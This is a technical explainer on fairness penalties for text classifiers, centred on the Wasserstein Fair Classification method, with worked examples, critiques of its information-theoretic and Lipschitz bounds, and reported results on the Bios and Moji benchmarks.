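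They minimise the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average amount one group's probabilities would have to move to match the other's. For single numbers and groups of equal size, one can compute it by sorting both lists and averaging the absolute differences between paired values. In the earlier example, three pairs differ by 0.125 and one by 0.375, so the distance is 0.1875. This penalty is above zero even though both groups have the same average probability.

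The positive rates at different thresholds make clear why the two penalties disagree:

| Threshold | Group A positive | Group B positive | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.525 | 25% | 100% | −75 points |
| 0.525 to 0.9 | 25% | 0% | +25 points |
| Above 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The difference between two groups' average probabilities equals the gap in their positive rates, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Here a gap of −0.75 over a threshold range of 0.125 cancels a gap of +0.25 over a range of 0.375. The Wasserstein distance averages the absolute value of the gap, so gaps of opposite sign do not cancel.

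If the distance is exactly zero, the two groups have equal positive rates at every threshold. A small distance can still leave very different rates. If every text in group A has a probability of 0.51 and every text in group B has 0.49, the distance is only 0.02, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier labels all of group A positive and none of group B. Training will rarely reach exactly zero, so one still has to check the difference in positive rates at the threshold in use.

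With more than two classes, matching the distribution of each class's probability is not enough either. Take three biographies from each group, with the probabilities in the order nurse, physician, surgeon:

| Group A | Label | Group B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Nurse | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Physician |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | Physician | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Nurse |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Physician | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Nurse |

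In both groups the probabilities of nurse are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and those of physician and surgeon match as well. The classifier still labels one person in group A a nurse and two in group B, because argmax depends on which probabilities occur together in each text. To prevent this, a penalty has to compare the joint distribution of all the probabilities in the two groups. With 28 occupations, the distance between these distributions can no longer be computed by sorting and is much harder to estimate.

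### Output penalties in software and in text classification

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, offer output penalties for PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. One kind computes each group's rate from the probabilities and penalises its relative deviation from the overall rate. Its gradient is the same for every probability in a group. Another kind finds the nearest fair set of probabilities and penalises the distance to it, which moves some probabilities more than others. On four tabular datasets, the second kind achieved demographic parity and equal opportunity with less damage to the classifier's ranking of cases. Neither kind worked well for fairness definitions such as equal precision, where the number of positive predictions appears in the denominator.

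These penalties suit a classifier that samples its labels, but Buyl and colleagues warn that people may apply a hard threshold in practice. They suggest a scaled sigmoid for that case.

In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the fairness penalty to a text classifier's predicted probabilities. The penalty adds up the absolute differences, within each true class, between each group's average prediction and the average over all groups. They tested this on toxic comments, with race as the sensitive attribute, and on five medical occupations from Bias in Bios, with gender. However, they measure unfairness using predicted labels, by summing each group's deviations from the overall true and false positive rates.

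Besides an ordinary weighted sum of the two losses, they tried a method of their own, CPT, which steers training towards a chosen ratio of fairness loss to classification loss. It also averages gradients over successive batches, because a single batch may contain no texts from some groups. The results on biographies were as follows:

| Method | Setting | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Balanced | 91.1% | 8.68 |
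| Weighted sum | Most weight on fairness | 90.6% | 7.38 |
| CPT | Balanced | 85.3% | 7.84 |
| CPT | Most weight on fairness | 75.8% | 4.25 |

The plain weighted sum with most weight on fairness was both fairer and more accurate than CPT's balanced setting. CPT could reduce unfairness much further, but its accuracy then fell by almost ten points. On the toxic comments, the weighted sum was hard to control. Its second-strongest fairness setting gave 74.1% accuracy and an unfairness of 5.14. The strongest gave 50.8% accuracy and an unfairness of 0.11. Du and colleagues compare this result to a random model, which shows that a classifier can satisfy a heavy output penalty without learning the task.

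These figures do not show whether penalizing outputs works better than penalizing hidden vectors, because Leteno's group, who also tried their own penalty on the logits, used all 28 occupations and a different fairness score. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026), a study of court judgments, found no consistent reduction in group gaps. That result helps little here, because the penalty pushed apart the hidden vectors of words with opposite meanings and never compared groups.

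Output penalties nonetheless have practical advantages over constraints on a hidden layer. They act on the numbers that determine the label, so a designer can compute the smooth gap and the gap in labels from the same predictions and check whether they diverge. If they do, the designer can steepen the surrogate or choose another β. A penalty on average probabilities also needs no network besides the classifier, whereas WFC requires an attribute model and a critic that estimates the distance during training.

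An output penalty also constrains the classifier less, because the hidden vector can keep information about gender as long as the outputs do not differ between groups. Some of that information may help classify biographies correctly, so removing it from all 300 numbers in the vector could reduce accuracy without making the labels fairer.

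## When independent hidden representations guarantee fair predictions

A classifier computes its label only from the hidden vector. If the hidden vectors of women's and men's biographies have the same distribution, the labels do too, and demographic parity holds. But training never reaches exact independence, so a useful guarantee has to limit how unfair the labels can be when the hidden vectors are only nearly independent of gender. Leteno and colleagues offered an argument based on information theory in 2023 and added one based on distances in 2025.

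### The information argument

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

MI(U, V) = sum over all pairs (u, v) of p(u, v) × log [p(u, v) / (p(u) × p(v))]

The fraction compares how often u and v occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Mutual information is zero under independence and positive otherwise. In the earlier example of a dozen biographies, the mutual information between the predicted label and gender is 0.20 bits. The maximum for two equally large groups is 1 bit, which would mean that gender can always be determined from the label.

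Write Z for the classifier's hidden vector and V for the attribute model's. Their labels are Ŷ and Â. The 2023 argument then runs as follows:

1. Demographic parity holds exactly when MI(Ŷ, A) is zero, so a designer can pursue fairness by lowering MI(Ŷ, A).
2. The true attribute A is often unavailable, so the attribute model's guess Â takes its place.
3. Ŷ is a function of Z, and Â is a function of V.
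4. Processing a variable cannot add information about another one, so MI(Ŷ, Â) is at most MI(Z, V).

Lowering MI(Z, V) therefore lowers a ceiling on the dependence between the labels. The fourth step is the data-processing inequality. Leteno and colleagues prove their version by factoring a joint distribution:

p(Ŷ, Z, Â) = p(Ŷ | Z, Â) × p(Z | Â) × p(Â)

Because Z fully determines Ŷ, also knowing Â makes no difference, and the first factor is just p(Ŷ | Z). The three variables thus form a Markov chain, Â → Z → Ŷ, in which Â is related to Ŷ only through Z. The information that Â shares with Z and Ŷ together can be split in two ways:

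MI(Â, Z) + MI(Â, Ŷ given Z) = MI(Â, Ŷ) + MI(Â, Z given Ŷ)

The second term on the left is zero because of the chain, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so MI(Â, Z) ≥ MI(Â, Ŷ). By the same reasoning, the chain Z → V → Â gives MI(Z, V) ≥ MI(Z, Â). Combining the two inequalities completes the proof.

The proof is correct, but the ceiling can be far too high to be useful. On Bios, an ordinary classifier has a leakage of 98%. With equally large groups, that implies at least 0.86 bits of mutual information between the hidden vector and gender. WFC lowers the leakage only to 96.5%, which still implies at least 0.78 bits. A ceiling of 0.78 bits would allow a parity gap as large as the one in the dozen biographies, where 50 points corresponded to only 0.20 bits.

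### Trouble with mutual information

Mutual information is also hard to estimate. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proves that no method valid for every distribution can use N samples to establish, with high confidence, a lower bound that grows faster than the logarithm of N. For a batch of 128 texts, the limit is about 7 bits. The mutual information between two hidden vectors can be much larger. If each of the 257,000 training biographies in Bios has a distinct Z and a distinct V, each vector determines the other, and their mutual information over the training set is about 18 bits. Lower bounds are also unsuitable for a fairness penalty, because a low bound does not show that the true value is low.

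The true mutual information between continuous variables can be infinite. Suppose x is a random number between 0 and 1, Z = x and V = 1 − x. If we divide the ranges of Z and V into 1,024 equal bins each, the bin of Z determines the bin of V, so the binned variables share 10 bits of information. Each doubling of the number of bins adds another bit. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses a similar partition to prove that a continuous variable and a continuous function of it share infinite information.

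Z and V are both deterministic functions of the same text, so their mutual information can be infinite even though neither is a function of the other. Each has 300 dimensions. If the encoder's vectors vary in fewer than 600 independent directions, Z and V will typically satisfy some exact relation, which makes their mutual information infinite. The inequality MI(Z, V) ≥ MI(Ŷ, Â) then still holds but places no limit on MI(Ŷ, Â).

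Texts are discrete, which removes the infinity but creates another problem. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the information that a hidden layer shares with a discrete input does not depend on the weights, at least in networks with activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The information shared by Z and V also does not depend on them, as long as different texts get different vectors. It would stay at 18 bits however training adjusted the weights, so the gradient would be zero. The predicted label has the same defect, which hidden vectors were supposed to avoid.

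Practical estimators of mutual information return finite values that change during training because they group nearby vectors or add noise. But *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) warns that when the true mutual information is infinite, these estimates reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information itself.

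### The Wasserstein dependency measure

Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, keep the comparison between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones, but they measure the difference as a distance:

D(U, V) = W₁(p(U, V), p(U) × p(V))

W₁ is again the smallest average moving distance, now between two distributions of pairs. (The papers write I_W for D.) A sample from the joint distribution pairs a text's Z with its own V, while a sample from the product pairs that Z with the V of a randomly chosen text.

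The dozen biographies are small enough to work out D by hand for the predicted label and gender.

| Gender and label | Actual share | Share under independence | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 5/12 | 3.5/12 | +1.5/12 |
| Woman, surgeon | 1/12 | 2.5/12 | −1.5/12 |
| Man, nurse | 2/12 | 3.5/12 | −1.5/12 |
| Man, surgeon | 4/12 | 2.5/12 | +1.5/12 |

A quarter of the probability (3/12) has to move, from nurse to surgeon among women and from surgeon to nurse among men. As vectors, the two labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart, so D is 0.25 × √2, or about 0.354.

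Finding the cheapest plan is impractical for hidden vectors with hundreds of numbers. Training relies on an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual:

D(U, V) = largest value of [average of f(U, V) over true pairs − average of f(U, V) over shuffled pairs]

The maximum is over all functions f that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that f never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. In the example, the best f is √2 for the two combinations with a surplus and 0 for the others. Its average is 1.061 under the actual shares and 0.707 under independence, so the difference is again 0.354. WFC's critic approximates the best f.

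Catalano and Lavenant (2025), in *Measures of Dependence based on Wasserstein distances*, confirm that D is zero only when the variables are independent. They also caution that the value of D alone does not show how strong the dependence is, because judging its strength requires knowing the largest value D can take.

### What the measure means for labels

For predicted labels, D has a direct interpretation. Lemma 1 of Leteno and colleagues states that, with ordinary Euclidean distance,

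D(Ŷ, A) = (√2 / 2) × sum over groups a of P(A = a) × sum over classes y of |P(Ŷ = y | A = a) − P(Ŷ = y)|

With two classes and two equally large groups, this is 0.707 times the parity gap. The gap in the example is 5/6 − 2/6 = 0.5, which again gives 0.354. With any number of classes and a two-valued attribute, D(Ŷ, A) cannot exceed 0.707.

The second half of the lemma covers equal opportunity. Among texts whose true class is y, the dependence between the group and whether the predicted label is correct equals √2 times the average distance between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate, weighted by group size. In the example, the true positive rate for nurses is 1 for the four women, 1/2 for the two men and 5/6 overall, so the measure is 0.314. For surgeons it is 0.157.

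These weights make a gap count for less when one group is small. If men wrote 5% of the nurses' biographies, a gap of 0.5 in true positive rates would count as 0.067, compared with 0.354 if the groups were equally large. The fairness score counts the full gap in both cases.

WFC's penalty compares Z and V over all texts, not within each true class, so any guarantee it inherits concerns demographic parity, whereas the fairness score measures equal opportunity. A classifier can satisfy parity perfectly and still violate equal opportunity. Suppose it labelled three of the six women and three of the six men as nurses and made as few mistakes as possible. It would correctly label three of the four female nurses and both male ones, a gap of 0.25, and the gap for surgeons would be the same. Guaranteeing equal opportunity would require Z to be independent of the attribute among texts of the same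 true class.

### The same predictions with a smaller measure

In 2023, Leteno and colleagues proved their inequality for mutual information, then replaced mutual information with the Wasserstein measure. The inequality does not hold for that measure.

Suppose a classifier has a single hidden number, Z, which is +1 for texts it labels surgeon and −1 for texts it labels nurse. The output layer multiplies Z by 3 to get the difference between the two logits. Every man gets the label surgeon and every woman gets the label nurse, and there are equally many men and women. The attribute model's hidden number, V, is +1 for men and −1 for women. We then divide Z by 100 and multiply the output weight by 100.

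| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden number Z | +1 or −1 | +0.01 or −0.01 |
| Output weight | 3 | 300 |
| Difference between logits | +3 or −3 | +3 or −3 |
| Parity gap | 100 points | 100 points |
| MI(Z, V) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| D(Z, V) | 1 | 0.01 |
| D(Ŷ, Â) | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Making Z and V independent requires moving half the probability between the two values of Z. These values are 2 apart before the rescaling and 0.02 apart after it, so D(Z, V) falls from 1 to 0.01. Every prediction stays the same, so the classifier remains as unfair as possible. D therefore does not obey the data-processing inequality, which would prevent D(Z, V) from being smaller than D(Ŷ, Â).

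The same thing happens with vectors of any length. One way to make Z and V independent is to replace each Z with that of a random text while keeping every V unchanged, so D(Z, V) cannot exceed the average distance between the hidden vectors of two random texts. Catalano and Lavenant state this upper bound as a proposition and describe when D reaches it. Shrinking all the hidden vectors a hundredfold lowers the bound a hundredfold, whatever the vectors encode.

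Ozair and colleagues wanted their measure to depend on distances because they were training image networks to increase the dependence between two representations, and mutual information had let those networks exploit tiny differences between images. A fairness penalty instead trains a network to lower the measure, so the network can keep group information in tiny differences that barely affect it.

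A network that uses the function max(0, x) between layers can carry out the rescaling exactly. The WFC classifier can only approximate it, because it uses the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly linear close to zero but flattens out further away. But WFC's objective does not discourage the rescaling, and the method limits the size of the critic's weights but not the size of the weights in the classifier's output layer.

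Catalano and Lavenant divide D by its ceiling to get an index between 0 and 1. Doing the same here would remove the effect of scale, and the index is 1 in both columns of the table. But a classifier could still lower the index by adding a large, random hidden number that the output layer ignores. This would raise the ceiling without affecting the labels.

Leteno and colleagues computed D(Z, V) exactly on the training data after every epoch and compared it with the gaps in predicted labels on the test data. Larger values of β lowered both, but the fairness measures levelled off beyond a β of about 5. In a few epochs, D(Z, V) was smaller than the gaps it was meant to exceed. They attributed this to plotting D(Z, V) without the other terms of their bound.

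### A bound with Lipschitz constants and margins

Those other terms come from Theorem 5 of the 2025 paper, which takes into account how strongly the output layer magnifies differences between hidden vectors. It uses three quantities:

- L is the Lipschitz constant of the step from hidden vector to logits, the largest factor by which that step can stretch a distance. The same L has to hold for the classifier and the attribute model.
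- ξ is a margin chosen for the analysis. A text's own margin is the gap between its highest logit and the next highest.
- δ is the share of texts whose margin is below ξ in either network.

For Euclidean distance, the theorem states that

D(Ŷ, Â) ≤ 2 × (q / ξ) × [1 + ln(max(4, 2ξα / q) − 1)] + c × δ

where q = L × D(Z, V), c = √2 × √((classes − 1)² + (groups − 1)²) and α = c × (1 − δ).

The proof passes through a softened version of the labels. It multiplies the logits by a number λ and applies softmax, which gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 when λ is large. By the triangle inequality, D(Ŷ, Â) is at most the sum of three distances:

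1. from the hard labels to the softened ones, over true pairs;
2. from true pairs to shuffled pairs of softened labels;
3. from the softened labels back to the hard ones, over shuffled pairs.

The second distance is at most λ × L × D(Z, V), because the output layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L and the softmax by a factor of at most λ. The first and third distances are small for texts with a margin of at least ξ, since the softened label approaches the hard one exponentially fast as λ × ξ grows. The remaining texts account for the term c × δ. Increasing λ reduces the first and third distances but increases the second, and choosing λ to balance them produces the logarithm. The deployed classifier doesn't use λ, so choosing a different positive value wouldn't change its labels.

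The rescaling trick cannot lower the theorem's bound, because shrinking the hidden vectors a hundredfold divides D(Z, V) by at most 100, while enlarging the output weights to match multiplies L by 100. Leteno and colleagues introduce the theorem by calling the measure on hidden vectors an upper bound on the measure between predictions, which is true only with the added factors.

Suppose there are two classes and two groups, L is 1, the margin is 1 and 5% of texts fall below it. Then c is 2 and α is 1.9. For D(Z, V) = 0.01, the bound is

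2 × 0.01 × [1 + ln(379)] + 2 × 0.05 = 0.139 + 0.100 ≈ 0.24

By Lemma 1, a value of 0.24 corresponds to a parity gap of 34 points between equally large groups. For other values of D(Z, V), the result is as follows:

| D(Z, V) | Bound on D(Ŷ, Â) | Largest possible parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 34 points |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 17 points |
| Approaching 0 | 0.10 | 14 points |

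Texts close to the decision boundary prevent the last figure from reaching zero, because a very small change in their hidden vectors can change their labels. With a smaller ξ, fewer texts fall below the margin, but the first term grows because it contains 1/ξ. For example, with ξ = 0.5 and 2.5% of texts below it, the bound at D(Z, V) = 0.01 rises to 0.30.

The derivation in the appendix ends without the leading 2 that appears in the theorem. Without that 2, the bound in the worked example would fall from 0.24 to 0.17.

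For the 28 occupations of Bios, c is √2 × √(27² + 1), or about 38.2. If 5% of biographies are below the margin, the last term alone is 1.91. D(Ŷ, Â) can never exceed 0.707, so the theorem's bound excludes no possible value. It could exclude some only if fewer than 1.9% of biographies fell below the margin, which seems unlikely for a classifier that mislabels about 18% of them.

Much of this weakness comes from one loose step in the proof. For a text below the margin, the proof bounds the probability of each of the 27 rejected occupations by one half, or 13.5 in total, although these probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. Replacing 13.5 with 1 would reduce the last term to less than 0.2 and, with the other numbers unchanged, the whole bound to less than 0.4, which is weak but a real limit.

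### The cost of a predicted attribute

Theorem 5 limits the dependence of the labels on the attribute model's guess, not on the true attribute. Lemma 2 of Leteno and colleagues covers the difference:

D(Ŷ, A) ≤ D(Ŷ, Â) + 2√2 × P(Â ≠ A)

The attribute model is wrong for 11.5% of Moji's test tweets and 1% of the Bios biographies, so the extra term is 0.33 for Moji and 0.03 for Bios. With two classes and equally large groups, each percentage point of error can add as much as four points to the possible parity gap, so Moji's errors can add as much as 46 points. With Moji's attribute model, the bound of 0.24 in the earlier example would rise to 0.56, which allows a gap of 80 points.

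The lemma is pessimistic, but a large gap is possible. Suppose there are 2,000 tweets, 1,000 in each dialect, and an attribute model misclassifies 115 tweets from each. If the classifier labels exactly half of each predicted group positive, its labels are independent of Â. But it could still label positive all 115 African American English tweets that the attribute model missed, and label negative all 115 tweets that the model wrongly assigned to that dialect. The true positive-label rates would then be 61.5% for African American English and 38.5% for Standard American English, a 23-point gap that the penalty would not detect.

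That is half of what Lemma 2 allows. Part of the lemma's extra term covers attribute models that predict one group too often. This model does not, and when errors balance this way, the term is half as large, or 0.16 for Moji.

Theorem 3 replaces the attribute model's true error rate with its training error plus an allowance for overfitting. The allowance depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. On Bios, Leteno and colleagues trained the attribute model on 1% of the training set, about 2,570 biographies. With that much data, the allowance at 95% confidence would be about 1.9 even for a linear classifier on BERT's 768-dimensional representations, and an error rate can't exceed 1. Accuracy on held-out texts is a far better guide to the true error rate.

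### Two other measures of dependence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, apply their penalty to the classifier's output. If p and q are the densities of the predicted probability in the two groups, the penalty is

−log [(∫ p q)² / (∫ p² × ∫ q²)]

The measure is zero when the densities are the same and grows as they overlap less. Rescaling the hidden layer does not affect it, because the change cancels out before it reaches the probabilities. The formula itself is also unaffected by scale, so it might suit hidden vectors too, but Liu and colleagues did not apply it to them.

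Their experiments include one penalty on hidden vectors, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the groups' average hidden vectors after a non-linear transformation. On the Adult income data with gender as the attribute, the results were:

| Penalty | Acts on | Accuracy | Parity gap | Change in equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6% | 16.5 points | – |
| Difference in average output | Output | 82.4% | 1.3 points | +139% |
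| Maximum mean discrepancy | Hidden vectors | 81.9% | 2.5 points | +108% |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | Output | 83.3% | 2.4 points | −73% |

Liu and colleagues tested binary classification on tabular and image data, but not on text. In these tests, the penalty on hidden vectors had no advantage over the two penalties on outputs. Only the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty also reduced the equal-opportunity gap.

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that pulls each group's hidden vectors towards the same standard Gaussian distribution, which also brings the groups closer to each other. The penalty compares characteristic functions, which describe a distribution completely through the averages of exp(i t·z) over its vectors z at different frequencies t. The target has a fixed spread, so shrinking the hidden vectors raises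 the penalty instead of lowering it. Large output weights can still magnify any remaining difference between the groups.

A simpler version of the penalty matches only the mean and variance of each hidden number between groups, which does not guarantee fair labels. Sinigaglia and colleagues prove that when the group means are equal, the best logistic regression for predicting the attribute ignores the hidden vector. They conclude that the classifier being trained, whose last layer is also a logistic regression, has no access to the attribute. But suppose the hidden number is −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58 for four texts from one group, and 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58 for four from the other. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the simpler penalty is zero. With a cut-off at 0, the classifier labels 75% of the first group positive and 25% of the second.

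The full penalty would detect this difference, since the two distributions differ in shape. But the number of frequencies needed for a reliable estimate grows rapidly with the vector's length, and Sinigaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the method can become less effective in high dimensions. They tested it on tabular data, where each input has far fewer numbers than the 300 in a text classifier's hidden representation.

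## Wasserstein Fair Classification step by step

A small value of the Wasserstein measure does not by itself guarantee fair labels, so the case for WFC rests mostly on its results. The method uses four networks, listed here with their sizes for Bios:

| Network | Input | Hidden layers | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (BERT) | A biography | BERT's own | 768 numbers | None, its weights stay frozen |
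| Attribute model | The 768 numbers | Two of 300 units | Gender | Beforehand, then frozen |
| Classifier | The 768 numbers | Two of 300 units | Occupation | Throughout |
| Critic | Z and V, 600 numbers in total | One of 512 units | One score | Throughout |

Z is the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, and V is the output of the same layer in the attribute model. Z and V each consist of 300 numbers, which lie between −1 and 1 because both layers use the hyperbolic tangent. The critic's hidden layer uses max(0, x) instead. On Moji, the encoder is DeepMoji and the input has 2,304 numbers. The settings that Leteno and colleagues published in 2025 specify two hidden layers, correcting the single layer listed in 2023.

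The penalty changes only the small classifier. In 2023, Leteno and colleagues wrote that it constrains "the encoder part of the language model", but in their experiments the language model never changes. The penalty's gradient reaches the roughly 321,000 weights in the classifier's two hidden layers, but none of BERT's about 110 million weights. The output layer comes after Z, so only the classification loss trains it. Any information about gender in BERT's 768 numbers remains there for any other classifier that uses them.

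Leteno and colleagues kept the encoder frozen because fine-tuning it would complicate training and might prevent convergence, and because a frozen encoder is easy to swap for another. Training also takes less computation, since a developer can compute BERT's output and V once for each text, store them, and then train only the classifier and the critic. After training, the developer discards the attribute model and the critic. The encoder and the classifier are enough to predict an occupation, so nobody has to supply or guess the person's gender.

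The classifier's weights minimise

classification loss + β × [average C(Z, V) over true pairs − average C(Z, V) over shuffled pairs]

where C is the critic's score. The critic's weights maximise the part in square brackets, which is the training estimate of D(Z, V).

### One batch of four texts

Suppose a batch contains four biographies and, for simplicity, Z and V are single numbers. The model predicts surgeon when Z is positive and nurse when Z is negative. V is 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women. At this stage of training, the critic's score is 0.7 × |Z + V|, which is high when Z and V have the same sign.

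Each biography first keeps its own V. After shuffling, the female nurse has the male nurse's V, the female surgeon has the female nurse's, the male nurse has the male surgeon's, and the male surgeon has the female surgeon's.

| Biography | Z | Own V | Shuffled V | Score of true pair | Score of shuffled pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.19 | 0.07 |
| Female surgeon | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
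| Male nurse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Male surgeon | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.19 | 0.07 |
| Average | | | | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The penalty is the difference between the averages, 0.56. It is large because this classifier labels both women as nurses and both men as surgeons, so Z and V usually have the same sign before the shuffle and less often after it.

A critic update changes the critic's weights to increase this difference. A classifier update keeps the critic fixed and changes the classifier's weights to reduce it. For the female nurse, raising Z from −0.8 to −0.7 lowers the true pair's score by 0.07 and raises the shuffled pair's score by 0.07, which reduces the penalty by 0.035. The penalty therefore pushes her Z up towards zero, and it likewise pushes the male surgeon's Z down. The classification loss pushes both values the other way, because both labels are already correct and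 a more extreme Z would make the classifier more confident.

The penalty doesn't push the other two biographies in this batch, because the shuffle gave each of them a V from the same gender. In a batch of 128 with as many women as men, this happens to about half the texts. Every batch has a new shuffle, so the penalty pushes different texts each time.

The critic has to score Z and V jointly. If it scored them separately and added the results, the true and shuffled pairs would always have the same average score, because both sets contain the same four values of Z and the same four values of V. A linear critic has this form, so the penalty would be zero however unfair the classifier was. The hidden layer with max(0, x) allows a score like |Z + V|.

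### Clipping the critic's weights

The difference in averages is a Wasserstein distance only if the critic is 1-Lipschitz. Without this limit on its slope, doubling all the critic's scores would double the difference. Leteno's group enforces the limit by weight clipping, which moves any critic weight outside the range −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest endpoint after every critic update.

One can work out how steep the critic can still be. With 600 inputs, 512 hidden units and every weight at its limit, the largest possible slope is

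512 × 0.01 × 0.01 × √600 ≈ 1.25

This is close to the required 1, but a critic reaches it only if all the hidden units are active and contribute in the same direction. A critic like the one in the example, which needs half of its units for each sign of Z + V, reaches about 0.63. The penalty is therefore a rescaled and somewhat crude estimate of D.

The slope depends on the square of the clipping value. Leteno and colleagues also tried 0.1 and 0.001, for which the largest slopes would be about 125 and 0.0125. A tenfold change in the clipping value can change the penalty a hundredfold, so β = 1 is meaningful only alongside the clipping value of 0.01. Later work on Wasserstein critics has replaced clipping with smoother methods, such as penalising slopes that differ from 1. Leteno and colleagues tested some of these and got poorer results.

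### The training loop

One round of training consists of two loops. The first repeats these steps n_c times:

1. Draw 128 texts, compute Z and V for each, and shuffle the V's.
2. Change the critic's weights to increase the difference between the average scores.
3. Clip the critic's weights.

The second loop repeats two steps n_d times:

1. Draw a new batch of 128 texts, compute Z and V, and shuffle the V's.
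2. Change the classifier's weights to reduce the classification loss plus β times the difference.

| Setting | Bios | Moji |
|---|---|---|
| Critic updates per round (n_c) | 20 | 5 |
| Classifier updates per round (n_d) | 5 | 5 |
| Classifier learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Critic learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| β | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum number of rounds | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The papers call a round an epoch, although it is much shorter than a pass through the data. On Bios, the five classifier updates in a round use 640 biographies, so 10,000 rounds amount to about 25 passes through the training set.

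The 2023 paper gives the update counts for Bios the other way round, with 5 for the critic and 20 for the classifier. Both papers report the same Bios results, so one of the two lists is probably a misprint. The later paper's list, with more updates for the critic, is more plausible because the penalty approximates D only if the critic is close to the best one available. A critic that lags behind the classifier underestimates dependence. The group's experiments with other embeddings also use more critic updates than classifier updates.

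The printed algorithm is not enough on its own to implement WFC correctly. It omits the clipping, which appears only in the text, and specifies Adam for the critic, whereas the list of settings gives RMSProp. It also passes the critic's gradient to the optimiser without reversing its sign. Most libraries minimise by default, so the sign must be reversed to increase the difference. The algorithm loads the annotated sensitive attribute with every batch but correctly never uses it, because V replaces it.

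Leteno and colleagues chose these settings, and the layer that supplies Z and V, to give the lowest DTO on the validation set. DTO includes the fairness score, and computing that score requires the sensitive attribute of each validation text. They describe WFC as working without sensitive attributes during training, and the training loop doesn't use them, but their tuning did.

### Results on Moji and Bios

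The following are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moji | No penalty | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 61.2 ± 1.4 |
| Moji | WFC | 75.2 ± 0.1 | 91.4 ± 0.3 |
| Bios | No penalty | 82.3 ± 0.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Bios | WFC | 82.4 ± 0.1 | 89.0 ± 0.3 |

WFC reduced the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates by more than three quarters on Moji, from 38.8 points to 8.6, but by only about a quarter on Bios, from 14.9 to 11.0. The final version of the 2025 paper labels the accuracy figures "balanced accuracy", meaning the average over classes, but they are identical to the figures the 2023 paper calls accuracy.

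Much of the large improvement on Moji comes from the benchmark's skewed training set and balanced test set, since any method that discourages the dialect shortcut does better under that split. On Bios, gender and occupation are related in the test set too, but WFC still lost no accuracy. Its 0.1-point gain is not statistically significant.

In the 2025 comparison, some competing methods fine-tune BERT and others leave it frozen, as WFC does. INLP removes from the hidden vectors the directions that reveal the attribute, Adv uses adversarial training, and Con trains the hidden vectors by contrasting texts with one another. Gate takes the group label as an extra input, and DAFair works without group labels.

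| Method | Encoder | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WFC | Frozen | 75.2 | 91.4 | 82.4 | 89.0 |
| Adv | Frozen | 74.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Gate, balanced data | Frozen | 74.9 | 86.2 | 79.4 | 90.8 |
| Con, for parity | Frozen | 75.8 | 88.1 | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Con, for equal opportunity | Frozen | 74.1 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 |
| INLP | Fine-tuned | 73.3 | 85.6 | 82.3 | 88.6 |
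| Adv | Fine-tuned | 75.6 | 90.4 | 81.9 | 90.6 |
| Gate, balanced data | Fine-tuned | 76.2 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 90.4 |
| DAFair | Fine-tuned | 79.5 | 73.1 | 83.7 | 86.4 |

Among the methods with a frozen encoder, WFC offers the best combination of accuracy and fairness on both datasets. Gate is 1.8 points fairer than WFC on Bios but 3 points less accurate. With a fine-tuned encoder, Gate beats WFC on both measures on Bios, and Adv is 1.6 points fairer but half a point less accurate. Fine-tuning appears to matter about as much as the choice of method, since it raises Adv's fairness score from 81.5 to 90.4 on Moji.

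Most of these figures come from other papers. In 2023, Leteno's group ran only WFC and the classifier without a penalty, and copied the other results from Shen's and Han's papers. In 2025 they also ran DAFair. They argue that the comparison is fair because they built their code on FairLib and used similar data splits, evaluation and random seeds. The Moji dataset consists of DeepMoji vectors, and they say they had no access to the original tweets. It is unclear how BERT could be fine-tuned on such vectors, so the encoder column's labels for Moji are doubtful.

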